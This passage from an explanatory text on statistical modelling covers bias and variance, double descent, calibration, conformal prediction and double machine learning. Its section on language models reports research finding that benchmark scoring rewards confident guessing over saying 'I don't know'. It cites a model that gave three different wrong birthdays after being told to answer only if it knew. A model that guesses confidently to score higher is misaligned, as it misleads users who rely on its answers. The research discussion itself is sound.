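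Researchers can also build physical knowledge into a network. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 project in which Pablo Lemos and others recovered Newton's law of gravitation from orbital data, using a network with Newton's laws of motion built in. Liu's restriction to two past positions is a weaker version of the same idea. For weather models, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's press release on Zhang's results (KIT, 2026) recommends adding simulated extreme events to the training data, using methods from the statistics of extremes, and building hybrid models. Adding simulated extremes would let a model interpolate in some cases where it would otherwise have to extrapolate, but this would help only to the extent that the simulator is accurate.

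### What robustness requires

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that any system whose decisions are close to the best possible under each of a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates the data. The model becomes exact as the gap between the system's decisions and the best possible ones goes to zero.

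The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent gains 1 for treating an ill patient and loses 1 for treating a healthy one. It should treat whenever the probability of illness, p, is above one half. A shift that makes the patient healthy with probability q lowers the probability of illness to (1 − q)p. If the agent stops treating when q reaches 0.375, then (1 − 0.375)p = 0.5, and p must be 0.8. An observer can find p in the same way after a shift that forces everybody to smoke, and again after one that stops everybody from smoking. The difference between the two values of p is the effect of smoking on illness.

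The assumptions are strong. The agent must do well under every shift that changes how a single variable arises, and under every random mixture of such shifts. Its decision must not influence the variables that determine whether the decision was right. The best decision must differ between some of the shifts, since otherwise the agent could always make the same choice, which would reveal nothing about the causal model. That model covers only the variables that matter to the agent's reward.

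The theorem therefore implies little about a model that has survived one or two shifts. A network may forecast heat records well in 2022, but nobody has checked it under arbitrary changes to the atmosphere. The theorem also doesn't require anybody to write the causal model down. A flexible network could satisfy it, with the causal knowledge contained in the pattern of its decisions. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a similar result for agents that can pursue many different goals, and gives a method for recovering the workings of the environment from their behaviour.

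Richens and Everitt also assume that the agent knows which shift has occurred. Google's flu formula had no such information. Its only input was the share of searches that used its 45 terms, which could rise because of an epidemic, a television report or a new feature on Google's search page.

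## Complex phenomena: when simple models miss and flexible ones gain nothing

Models can also fail when every new case comes from the same distribution as the old ones. A small formula can be too simple for its subject, a flexible method can have too few cases to learn from, and the recorded inputs can contain too little information for any method to predict the outcome well. Statisticians separate these problems by splitting a model's expected squared error into three parts.

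### Noise, bias and variance

Let f(x) be the true average outcome at x, and let σ² be the variance of individual outcomes around it. Let f̂(x) be the prediction of a model fitted to a randomly drawn training set. Averaged over training sets and new outcomes,

$$E\left[(y-\hat f)^2\right] = \sigma^2 + \left(E[\hat f]-f\right)^2 + E\left[(\hat f-E[\hat f])^2\right]$$

The terms on the right are the noise, the squared bias and the variance. They come from writing the error as the sum of three gaps: from y to f, from f to the average prediction, and from the average prediction to this particular one. Squaring the sum gives the three terms plus cross-products, which average to zero because the noise in a new outcome is independent of the training set. The formula behind bagging is the same split with noise and bias combined in one term.

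Suppose plants grow 10 centimetres more than usual if they get both fertiliser and extra light, and no more than usual if they get only one of them. Growth also varies between individual plants, with a variance of 4. A researcher varies these two conditions and four others that have no effect, such as the colour of the pot, and grows the same number of plants under each of the 64 combinations of the six yes–no conditions.

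A data modeller fits a formula that adds a separate effect for each condition, which requires fitting seven numbers. An algorithmic modeller predicts the average of the plants in each combination, as a fully grown decision tree would, which requires fitting 64. In this balanced design, the variance is the count of fitted numbers times σ², divided by the number of plants.

| Method | Plants | Squared bias | Variance | Noise | Expected error |
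|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive formula | 64 | 6.25 | 0.44 | 4 | 10.7 |
| Average per combination | 64 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Additive formula | 640 | 6.25 | 0.04 | 4 | 10.3 |
| Average per combination | 640 | 0 | 0.4 | 4 | 4.4 |

On average, the additive formula predicts 7.5 centimetres of extra growth for plants with both treatments and 2.5 for plants with one, so its average prediction is always off by 2.5 centimetres. Using more plants hardly reduces this error. The group averages are unbiased, and their variance falls to a tenth with ten times as many plants.

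With 64 plants and a noise variance of 36 instead of 4, the additive formula would have an expected error of 46, against 72 for the flexible method. A wrong formula can therefore predict better than a method that can represent the truth. An analyst who knew the mechanism would do better than either by using a formula with only a baseline and a joint effect, which has an expected error of about 4.1 in the original example.

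If nobody had recorded which plants got extra light, plants with identical records would grow by different amounts. What counts as noise depends on what the researcher has measured, so the average noise would rise from 4 to 16.5, and no method could remove it.

When many causes interact, data models typically fail through bias. Twenty yes–no causes form 190 pairs and over a million combinations, and a short formula leaves out nearly all of them. Algorithmic models typically fail through variance when cases are scarce. With real data nobody knows the true function f, so held-out accuracy reflects only the combined effect of bias, variance and noise.

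### Breiman's third lesson

Breiman named his third lesson after the mathematician Richard Bellman, who coined the phrase "the curse of dimensionality". One form of the curse is that cases become far apart as inputs are added. If cases are spread evenly over the range of a single input, the 1% nearest to a new case occupy 1% of that range. With ten inputs, a cube that holds 1% of the cases must cover 63% of the range of each input, so even the nearest cases can be far away. Textbooks therefore told analysts to reduce many variables to a few before fitting a model.

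Breiman argued that this throws information away, and that analysts can sometimes do better by adding thousands of new variables computed from the old ones. Amit and Geman's digit reader worked this way. They defined many thousands of small geometric features and averaged more than 1,000 shallow trees, choosing each split from a random sample of 100 features.

His other example was Vladimir Vapnik's support vector machine, which separates two classes with a flat boundary placed as far as possible from the nearest cases on either side. Those cases, called support vectors, alone determine the boundary.

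Often no flat boundary separates the classes. For instance, if one class has x between −1 and 1 and the other has x outside that range, no single cut-off on x separates them. With x² as a second input, a cut-off at x² = 1 separates them. On the handwritten ZIP codes, a flat boundary separated the classes once the inputs included all products of up to four pixels. Although a 256-pixel image has about 186 million such products and there were only 7,291 training digits, the test error was 4.1%, lower than that of the purpose-built neural network or the random forest.

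The computer never writes out the 186 million products, because the algorithm needs only a measure of similarity between pairs of images, and a short formula gives it. Vapnik also proved a bound on the expected error that does not mention the number of inputs:

$$E[\text{error}] \;\le\; \frac{E[\text{number of support vectors}]}{N-1}$$

Here N is the number of training cases. Removing a case that isn't a support vector leaves the boundary where it was, so the machine would still classify that case correctly. Only support vectors can be misclassified when left out. But adding dimensions tends to increase the number of support vectors, and Breiman warned that too many of them make the bound useless.

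Breiman's gene-expression example had 81 lymphoma samples of three types, with the activity of 4,682 genes measured in each. With far more variables than cases, ordinary least squares cannot give a unique answer, because infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the samples perfectly. Breiman ran a random forest on all the genes and reported a "low" error rate, without giving a figure. The forest also scored the importance of every gene. These scores agreed with other algorithmic methods and seemed to him to show sharper detail. He concluded that newer methods "thrive on variables".

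That depends on how many of the variables carry information. The rule that selects 4 candidate variables out of 14 at each split would select 13 genes out of 4,682. If 500 genes differed between the types of lymphoma, about 77% of splits would have at least one of them among the 13 candidates. If only five differed, 1.4% of splits would have one, and nearly every split would use a gene unrelated to the disease.

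### Models that fit the noise and still predict

In the textbook account of bias and variance, test error follows a U-shaped curve as a model grows. It falls while the bias shrinks, then rises once the added variance outweighs the reduction in bias. Large neural networks did not follow this curve. They had enough parameters to fit every training case exactly, including the noise, yet they predicted new cases well.

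Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named the pattern "double descent" in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018). As the model grows, test error follows the U down and then up to a peak near the size at which the model can just fit the training data perfectly. It then falls again, sometimes below the bottom of the U.

Linear regression shows how this can happen. Take n cases and p uncorrelated inputs that follow bell curves. If p is larger than n, many sets of coefficients fit perfectly, and the usual choice is the set with the smallest sum of squares. Step-by-step training that starts from zero ends there by itself. The variance that comes from the noise is then

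$$\sigma^2\,\frac{p}{n-p-1}\;\;(p<n-1), \qquad \sigma^2\,\frac{n}{p-n-1}\;\;(p>n+1)$$

With 100 cases, this gives:

| Inputs | Variance due to noise, in multiples of σ² |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

Near 100 inputs, the model can only just fit every case exactly, and doing so takes extreme coefficients. With 1,000 inputs, it can fit the noise through many small adjustments that barely affect new predictions. The formula also shows that more data can hurt. With 98 inputs, going from 50 cases to 100 raises this variance from about 1.1σ² to 98σ². A penalty on large coefficients flattens the peak.

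But low variance does not guarantee good predictions. In this example, a model with 1,000 inputs and 100 cases misses 90% of the variation the inputs could have predicted, because it spreads small coefficients over all the inputs, which poorly approximates the real relation. Very large models predict well only if training favours solutions that resemble the real relation. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) attributes the second descent to well-chosen "inductive biases", the built-in preferences of a model and its training method.

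The bias-variance decomposition holds for any model, including those that show double descent. Double descent contradicts the assumption that variance must keep rising with the number of parameters. *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (2024) adds that the classical theory often considered new outcomes at the same inputs as the training cases. In that setting, every model that fits the training data perfectly makes the same predictions, so the second descent appears only when the inputs are new too.

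For random forests, the explanation is close to Breiman's own. Belkin's group first enlarged single trees until they fitted the training data perfectly, then added more trees. Alicia Curth and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that these are two different ways of adding parameters, and that adding trees lowers variance by averaging. For deep networks the theory is less complete. *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2020) splits the variance further by source: the choice of training cases, their noise, and the random starting weights.

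### Ordinary tables

Most data analysts work with tables that have one row per case and one column per variable. Besides linear and logistic regression, they commonly use boosted trees, a series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. A newer option is the tabular foundation model, a neural network trained in advance on many other tables, often artificial ones. The analyst gives it the training rows along with the new cases, and it returns predictions without further fitting.

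*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 methods on 51 carefully chosen tables. Even after tuning, linear and logistic regression ranked below a random forest with default settings. On average, the best method on each table had an error 21% lower than the forest's and 9% lower than that of CatBoost, a boosted-tree program also run with default settings. Foundation models did best on small tables.

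A year later there was still no overall winner among the flexible methods. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared boosted trees, neural networks and the foundation model TabPFN on 1,815 tables. Boosted trees were best on 31.6% of them, neural networks on 33.9% and TabPFN on 34.5%. The study included no linear model and dropped tables on which every trial model scored very high or very low, so it cannot show how often flexible models do no better than simple ones.

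*Beyond IID* (2026) compared models on 142 tables, which still include the hepatitis data. Foundation models were clearly best on half of the tables and tied for best on another 20%. They fell behind on tables with more than 100,000 rows and on tables whose test cases came from new groups, such as hospitals absent from the training data. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes TabPFN.

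Medical tables are closer to Breiman's gene-expression example. Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues (2026), in *TabBioMed*, tested 21 methods on 94 biomedical tables, some with tens of thousands of columns:

| Method | Average rank among 21 |
|---|---|
| TabICLv2 (foundation model) | 8.0 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 9.1 |
| Ridge regression | 11.2 |
| Random forest | 11.6 |
| Plain linear model | 15.2 |
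| Single decision tree | 18.8 |

Ridge regression is a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients. It has the same form as the plain linear model, so its lead over that model comes from lower variance. It also finished slightly ahead of the random forest. The top ten methods, all flexible, did not differ significantly from one another.

The foundation models' lead over classical methods such as ridge regression and support vector machines shrank as the number of columns per case grew. This qualifies Breiman's remark about methods that thrive on variables. Foundation models still had the highest ratings on classification tables with many columns and few cases, but these are the tables on which a penalised linear formula falls least far behind.

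### Predicting how children's lives turn out

The Fragile Families Challenge tested whether flexible methods could beat a small formula on a complex social question. It used data from the Fragile Families study, which has followed thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000. Researchers have interviewed the children, their parents and their teachers, and have published more than 750 articles using the data. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues organised the contest before outsiders could see the data collected at age 15, and reported it in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020).

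Participants received 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering birth to age 9. For half of the families they also received six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades, the child's grit (perseverance), eviction, material hardship, whether the main caregiver had been laid off, and whether the caregiver had taken part in job training. They had to predict these outcomes for other families, and 160 teams made valid submissions. The organisers scored each on held-out families by

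$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum (y_i-\bar y_{\text{train}})^2}$$

A score of 0 means the predictions are no better than predicting the training average for every family, and 1 means they are perfect.

The best R² scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. With an R² of 0.2, the typical error falls by only 11%, and with an R² of 0.05, by less than 3%. The benchmark was a linear or logistic regression on four variables chosen by an expert: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the birth, and a measure of the outcome, or of something close to it, at age 9. The best submissions, many of which used complex machine learning, were only somewhat better than this benchmark, and many others were worse.

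The teams used very different techniques, yet their predictions were closer to one another than to the truth. Combining the submissions did not substantially improve the predictions. Nearly all the teams did badly on the same families, such as those whose children had unusually high or low grades or those who had been evicted.

The unexplained variation is not necessarily noise. All the teams learned from the same 2,000 or so families, so a peculiarity of that sample would have misled them all in the same direction. Their agreement shows that the choice of technique mattered little, but a much larger sample might still have helped. The data also left out genetic and geographic information for privacy reasons, and the outcomes were self-reported.

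Salganik and colleagues offer three ways to reconcile the 750 articles with these scores. Researchers may understand children's lives poorly. Prediction may be the wrong test of understanding, since a study can accurately describe a wealth gap between groups without predicting anyone's wealth. Or researchers' understanding may be correct but lack a theory of why such outcomes are hard to predict. Lundberg and others later interviewed 40 of the families at length and argued that researchers should expect many life outcomes to be unpredictable, even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

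### Predicting how proteins fold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists want to predict the shape from the sequence. Experiments in the 1960s showed that some proteins refold correctly by themselves after being unfolded, so the sequence must contain most of the information needed to determine the shape. The physical forces are also known, but every part of the chain can interact with many others, and nobody found a compact formula that turns a sequence into a shape. Simulating the physics was too slow or too inaccurate for most proteins.

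Every two years since 1994, researchers have tested their methods for predicting proteins' shapes in a contest called CASP, which uses proteins whose shapes laboratories have determined but not yet published. In 2020 Google DeepMind's neural network AlphaFold 2 won by a wide margin. John Jumper and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2021 that its typical error in placing a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

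AlphaFold learned from over 100,000 experimentally determined structures. It also used large databases of related proteins from different species, which help predict a protein's shape because two amino acids that touch tend to change together over evolution. When a protein had fewer than about 30 known relatives, AlphaFold's accuracy dropped substantially. Its designers also built in knowledge of geometry, for example that the distances between three points must be able to form a triangle. This reduced the number of wrong answers the network had to learn to avoid.

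The families and the proteins are both complex, so complexity alone is not enough to predict whether flexible methods will do better than simple ones. A protein's sequence largely determines its shape, while a caregiver's layoff when the child is 15 may depend on an employer's decision that no interview at age 9 could have recorded. AlphaFold was also trained on many times more data than the models of the families. Language, too, has vast amounts of data, which helps explain why the many-parameter models that Norvig defended succeeded there.

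An analyst who doesn't know which kind of problem they have can refit each method on growing shares of the data and plot the held-out error. In the plant example, the additive formula's error stays near 10 however many plants are used, while the averages' error falls towards 4. If a flexible method's error is still falling, it needs more cases. If a simple and a flexible method both level off at the same high error, the analyst probably needs better measurements rather than a better algorithm. The teams in the Fragile Families Challenge agreed to publish their code, so researchers with access to the data could run this test by training the same models on a quarter and then half of the training families.

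## False certainty: what each culture's confidence statements leave out

The teams in the Fragile Families Challenge knew from their held-out scores how little they could predict. Other analysts attach a narrow interval or a confidence of 99% to predictions that are no better. Data modellers usually derive these numbers from the assumed formula, and algorithmic modellers often take them from the algorithm's output. In both cases the number can look precise even when the model is badly wrong.

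### Intervals that take the formula for granted

A 95% confidence interval for a coefficient runs from about two standard errors below the estimate to about two above it. If the model is true, 95% of samples will give an interval that contains the true value. The interval allows only for sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows. It leaves out any error in the model's formula, which a larger sample does not reduce.

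At the invented university, gender has no effect on pay, but the straight-line regression on 200 men and 200 women finds a gap of about 1,000 dollars. The textbook formula gives that gap a 95% interval of roughly 370 to 1,630 dollars. With 20,000 men and 20,000 women, the interval narrows to about 940 to 1,060 dollars, around the same wrong estimate. Both intervals miss the true gap of zero because the formula assumes the straight-line model is correct. The prediction interval for the falling body was too narrow for the same reason.

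Kass thinks statistical uncertainty is usually smaller than the total of the uncertainties that nobody has quantified. In 1983 he commented on a paper in which DuMouchel and Harris estimated the risk of human lung cancer from substances such as roofing tar and diesel emissions. They had no human data for six of their nine substances, so they used a formula to carry over results from mice and cell cultures. Kass admired the attempt but warned of "overstated precision". The intervals depended on the formula relating mice to people correctly, and no human data existed to test this for the six substances. In the studies that gave many analysts the same dataset, each team's interval also left out the spread between teams.

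Journals can add to the problem by preferring significant results, which tend to overstate the true effect. Gelman calls this a "winner's curse" in *Reflections on Breiman's Two Cultures of Statistical Modeling*. An estimate is significant only if it is at least about two standard errors from zero, so if the true coefficient equals one standard error, every significant estimate is at least about twice the true size.

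### The early IHME forecasts of COVID-19 deaths

On 26 March 2020 the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington, published forecasts of COVID-19 deaths and hospital demand for every American state. Within days the White House was citing them. According to IHME's *Why our COVID-19 total death projections for the United States* (2020), the method was curve-fitting. In outline, the model assumed that daily deaths in a state follow a bell curve:

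$$\text{deaths on day } t = h\,e^{-\alpha^2(t-\beta)^2}$$

Here h is the height of the peak, β is its date, and α sets how steeply deaths rise and fall. IHME estimated these numbers from the deaths so far, and used the course of the epidemic in Wuhan and elsewhere to fill in what a state's own data could not yet show. The formula doesn't represent how people infect one another.

A bell curve falls as fast as it rises. No choice of h, α and β gives a fast rise followed by a slow decline, so the intervals did not account for that possibility. The Johns Hopkins University NCRC review *Forecasting COVID-19 impact on hospital bed-days, ICU-days, ventilator-days and deaths* made this criticism and added that the approach would also handle resurgences poorly.

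IHME also made a mistake in calculating the intervals, because it fitted the curve to cumulative deaths and treated each day's error as independent of the last. Today's total is yesterday's total plus today's deaths, so if yesterday's total was above the curve, today's probably is too. Ignoring this makes the intervals too narrow.

Chin, Samia and colleagues (2020), in *A Case Study in Model Failure?*, checked IHME's forecasts for New York State up to 14 days ahead. For the forecasts made in the last week of March, 45.7% of the actual daily death counts fell outside the 95% intervals, where about 5% should have. IHME then revised the model and widened the intervals to between 300 and 2,000 deaths a day, but 26% of the counts still fell outside. Another revision on 4 May narrowed the intervals, and 47.4% fell outside. In the first and last versions, the intervals for seven days ahead did better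 than those for the next day.

The forecasts of intensive care beds were worse. IHME's forecasts for 1 April, issued between 25 and 31 March, had intervals 5,000 to 15,000 beds wide, and every interval was entirely above the actual number. Chin and colleagues connect such overestimates with New York's decision to discharge more than 4,500 COVID-19 patients to nursing homes to free hospital beds. But the state issued that directive on 25 March, a day before IHME announced its forecasts, so they can't have prompted it, although later overestimates may have made it seem justified.

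Other models of the same period had similar problems. The University of Texas at Austin model also used a bell-shaped curve, and its 95% intervals missed 14.6% of New York's daily counts one day ahead and 67.5% two weeks ahead. A model from Los Alamos National Laboratory came closest to its stated coverage, but it started on 16 April, after the main decisions. The death counts were also uncertain, since five public sources gave different numbers for the same days, and one had a negative number of deaths on 19 April because of a correction.

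Schroeder (2021), in *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions*, defends IHME against the charge that it badly underestimated national deaths. In early April the model projected about 60,000 deaths in the first wave, and by the end of May the country had 107,000. But according to the heading on IHME's website, the projections assumed "full social distancing through May 2020", which most of the country never had. Schroeder reads the 60,000 as a claim about what would happen under that policy, so the actual death toll cannot refute it. He admits that IHME's director spoke of it as a forecast.

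This is a reasonable defence of the national total, but not of New York's daily counts. People who died of COVID-19 had typically caught it about three weeks earlier, so most of the deaths in a two-week forecast came from infections that had already happened. Whether states kept their restrictions through May made little difference to those deaths.

The national intervals also left out uncertainty about policy. In late April IHME's range for total deaths was about 30,000 to 126,000, according to the Center for Health Journalism's *Tracking COVID-19 models can feel like a brutal roller coaster*. On 20 May its central estimate was 143,357, above the top of that range. IHME gave the lifting of restrictions as the main reason, and also mentioned that epidemics had flatter and longer peaks than it had expected. By then IHME had combined the curve with a model of disease transmission.

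Good coverage was possible in those months, at least for easier targets. *Curating a COVID-19 data repository and forecasting county-level death counts* (2020) reports week-ahead intervals for American counties that contained the actual count about 95% of the time. Many of those counties had few or no deaths, which made their counts easier to predict.

### Scores that look like probabilities

Algorithmic modellers often publish a prediction with only the model's average error on a test set. A doctor who knows that a model is right for 90% of patients still doesn't know whether its prediction for a particular patient is doubtful. Many algorithms produce a score for each case, but the score may not be a probability. In the earlier bagging example, class 1 gets about 60% of the trees' votes, although 90% of the cases belong to it. The majority vote is the best prediction, but reading the vote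 share as a probability would understate the chance of class 1 by about 30 percentage points.

A neural network that sorts images into classes computes a number z for each class and converts these numbers into positive scores that add up to 1:

$$\hat p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

People usually call the largest score the network's confidence. The scores add up to 1, as probabilities do, but the largest score may not match how often the network is right.

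Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define a perfectly calibrated model as one for which

$$P(\text{prediction is correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

for every p. Of 100 predictions with a confidence of 80%, about 80 should be right. Suppose that a model makes 1,000 predictions, with these results:

| Stated confidence | Predictions | Correct | Observed accuracy | Gap |
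|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 128 | 64% | 4 points |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 500 | 425 | 85% | 10 points |

The model's confidence is slightly too low at 60% and too high at 80% and 95%. The usual summary is the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by each confidence level's share of the predictions. Here it is 0.2 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 8.8 points.

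Calibration differs from accuracy. Paramedics revived 24 of the 168 cardiac arrest patients in the Stanford data. A model that gave every patient a 14% chance of revival would be almost perfectly calibrated on those patients but useless for telling them apart.

In 2005, researchers found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on yes–no problems. Guo and colleagues found that the larger networks of 2017 no longer were. On a set of photographs in 100 classes, a small, older type of network had a calibration error of 4.85%, while a far more accurate 110-layer network had an error of 16.53%, mostly from overconfidence.

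"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" gives a plausible but unproven explanation for why networks become overconfident. Training minimises a penalty of −ln p̂, where p̂ is the score for the right class. Once the network classifies nearly all the training images correctly, training can still reduce the penalty by raising these scores. Raising a score from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the penalty from 0.105 to 0.010. In one training run, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the penalty on them got worse, so an analyst who checked only held-out accuracy would have seen an improvement.

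Guo and colleagues also found a simple remedy, *temperature scaling*. The analyst divides every z by the same number T, chosen so that the scores best fit a held-out set. If the z values for two classes are 4 and 0, the confidence is 98%. With T = 2, it becomes 88%. The largest z stays the largest, so the network's predictions and accuracy don't change. For the 110-layer network, temperature scaling cut the calibration error from 16.53% to 1.26%.

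As *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) explains, temperature scaling adjusts whether a network is too sure or not sure enough on average. The right T for ordinary images can be wrong for others. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested this by distorting images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. Every method they tried became less accurate and less well calibrated as the distortion grew. Across all the distorted versions of ImageNet, the median calibration errors were:

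| Method | Median calibration error |
|---|---|
| Network as trained | 10.2% |
| Temperature scaling | 7.2% |
| Dropout (averaging runs with random parts switched off) | 4.3% |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.2% |

The ensemble takes advantage of underspecification by averaging the scores of ten networks that differ only in the randomness of their training. The networks agree on ordinary images and disagree more on strange ones, so their average score falls when an image is unlike the training data. Most of the gain came from the first five networks. The ranking did not hold on advertising data, where the ensemble's median calibration error was about the same as the single network's, and temperature scaling raised the error from 9.7% to 11.3%.

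### Language models and the reward for guessing

By 2025 much of the research on overconfidence concerned language models, which can state a falsehood as fluently as a fact. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true–false questions, so Guo's finding that size harms calibration does not always hold. When models answer freely, however, they systematically overestimate their chance of being correct, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). Companies train them partly on human ratings, and raters often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one.

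In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues put much of the blame on grading. They asked a leading model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

On most benchmarks, a right answer scores one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so a model scores best by always guessing. Suppose two models can each correctly answer 600 of 1,000 questions about people's birthdays. The first answers "I don't know" to the other 400 and scores 60.0%. The second picks random dates for those 400, gets about one right and 399 wrong, and scores 60.1%, which puts it higher on a leaderboard.

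If a wrong answer lost one point, a guess with probability p of being right would have an expected score of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so guessing would raise it only above 50% confidence. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to adopt scoring like this so that they stop penalising uncertainty. They think extra tests for false statements will do little while the main benchmarks still reward guessing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* acknowledges that the tests don't cause the errors directly.

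Some errors start earlier, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can learn them only one at a time. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the version that Kalai's group published in *Nature*, uses an old statistical result: the share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample estimates the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, about 20% of the birthdays that come up later will be new to the model. A model that has learned to write plausible birthdays will then supply false ones, and Kalai's group expects an error rate of at least 20% at this stage, even if the training text contains no mistakes.

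*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* describes a 2024 proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on every input. Kalai and colleagues, however, point out that a model that always says "I don't know" makes no false statements. Such a model is useless, but it shows that a model can avoid errors by abstaining. The scoring rule affects whether developers train it to do so.

### Conformal prediction

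Conformal prediction puts an interval around the output of any model, including a black box. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed it from the late 1990s, and Bradic and Zhu count it among the tools that statisticians have since built around algorithmic learning. In its simplest form, an analyst who wants 90% intervals for ozone forecasts would proceed as follows:

1. Fit any model f to the training data.
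2. Apply it to 99 further cases that played no part in the fitting, and record the size of each error, |y − f(x)|.
3. Sort the 99 errors and take the 90th smallest. Call it q.
4. For a new case, report the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

With n held-out cases and a permitted miss rate α, the analyst sets q to the k-th smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. If q is 12 units and the forecast is 80, the interval is 68 to 92. A poor model has large errors and so gets wide intervals.

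The guarantee follows from counting. Add the new case's error to the 99 others. If the new case is no different in kind from the held-out ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The interval misses only if the new error is larger than q, which means that it ranks 91st or higher. Without ties, the chance of that is 10 in 100. In symbols,

$$P\left(|y_{new} - f(x_{new})| \le q\right) \;\ge\; \frac{k}{n+1} \;\ge\; 1-\alpha$$

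The argument's only assumption about the data is *exchangeability*, which means that the held-out cases and the new one would be equally probable in any order. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy it. The argument needs no formula for how y arises and no large-sample approximation. The analyst must also fix the model before looking at the held-out errors, because any leakage between the training and held-out data would make those errors too small.

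Exchangeability fails when conditions change. If an analyst had calibrated the nearest-neighbour model of the falling body on drops of up to 2 seconds, q would have been at most 2 centimetres, but the model's prediction at 4 seconds was almost 59 metres short. Conformal prediction would not have been a safe fix for IHME's curve either, because errors from the weeks when deaths were rising need not resemble errors from the weeks after the peak.

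The 90% coverage is also an average over all cases. Suppose nine patients in ten are adults and the rest are children, and the model's errors are always below 5 for adults and always larger for children. Intervals of ±5 or slightly less cover about 90% of patients, and nearly all the misses are children. If the hospital has data on enough children, it can calibrate separately for them, which restores the guarantee for children as a group. It can also divide each error by an estimate of the case's difficulty, so that harder cases get wider intervals. Neither step guarantees 90% coverage for each individual patient, and no method can do so for every distribution while keeping the intervals narrow enough to be useful.

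The guarantee also averages over the choice of held-out cases. With 99 of them, the true coverage of the resulting intervals typically differs from 90% by about 3 points, and the analyst can't tell whether it is too high or too low. Using more held-out cases reduces this variation.

The method allows any model and uses held-out errors instead of a test of fit, as the algorithmic culture does. It also adopts the data modelling culture's idea that an interval should have a stated error rate backed by a proof.

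### Double machine learning

A conformal interval is about a prediction, and many researchers want an interval for an effect, such as how much a treatment changes an outcome. Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues published a method for this in 2018, called double machine learning. Let y be the outcome, d the treatment and x everything else on record. The method assumes

$$y = \theta d + g(x) + u, \qquad d = m(x) + v$$

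where θ is the effect the researcher wants, and the noise terms u and v average zero for every x. The functions g and m can have any shape. The researcher estimates θ in four steps:

1. Split the cases into two halves. On the first half, train one black box to predict the outcome y from x, without the treatment, and another to predict the treatment d from x.
2. On the second half, subtract the predictions to get the residuals ỹ and d̃, the parts of outcome and treatment that x does not predict.
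3. Swap the halves and repeat, so that every case has residuals from models that never saw it.
4. Regress the outcome residuals on the treatment residuals:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum \tilde d\,\tilde y}{\sum \tilde d^{\,2}}$$

One way to estimate how an outcome depends on a variable d is to predict both from the other variables, then regress the errors in predicting the outcome on the errors in predicting d. Ragnar Frisch and Frederick Waugh proved in 1933 that if both predictions are ordinary linear regressions on the same full set of cases, this gives exactly the coefficient of d in the usual regression of the outcome on all the variables. Double machine learning replaces those two regressions with flexible methods.

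In the clinic example, when symptoms are recorded, the black boxes estimate how often the clinic scans patients with and without symptoms, and each group's cancer risk. Among patients with the same symptoms, those scanned have no more cancer than the rest, so the residuals are unrelated and the estimated effect is about zero. The raw difference in cancer rates between scanned and unscanned patients was 5.4 percentage points.

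Black boxes make mistakes, and the method's main attraction is how little these matter. Suppose that the outcome predictions are off by a(x) and the treatment predictions by b(x). In a large sample,

$$\hat\theta \approx \frac{\theta\,E[v^2] + E[ab]}{E[v^2] + E[b^2]}$$

The errors appear only as products, ab and b². The terms with a single error, such as a times v, drop out because v averages zero for every x. If a and b are each about 0.1, their products are about 0.01. If a researcher instead used a black box only to estimate g(x), subtracted that estimate from y and regressed the result on d, the error in g would be multiplied by d itself. Because d doesn't average zero, an error of 0.1 could carry over almost in full to the answer.

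This is also why the researcher has to split the cases. A black box trained on a case would fit some of that case's noise, so its error would be related to u or v, and the single-error terms would no longer drop out.

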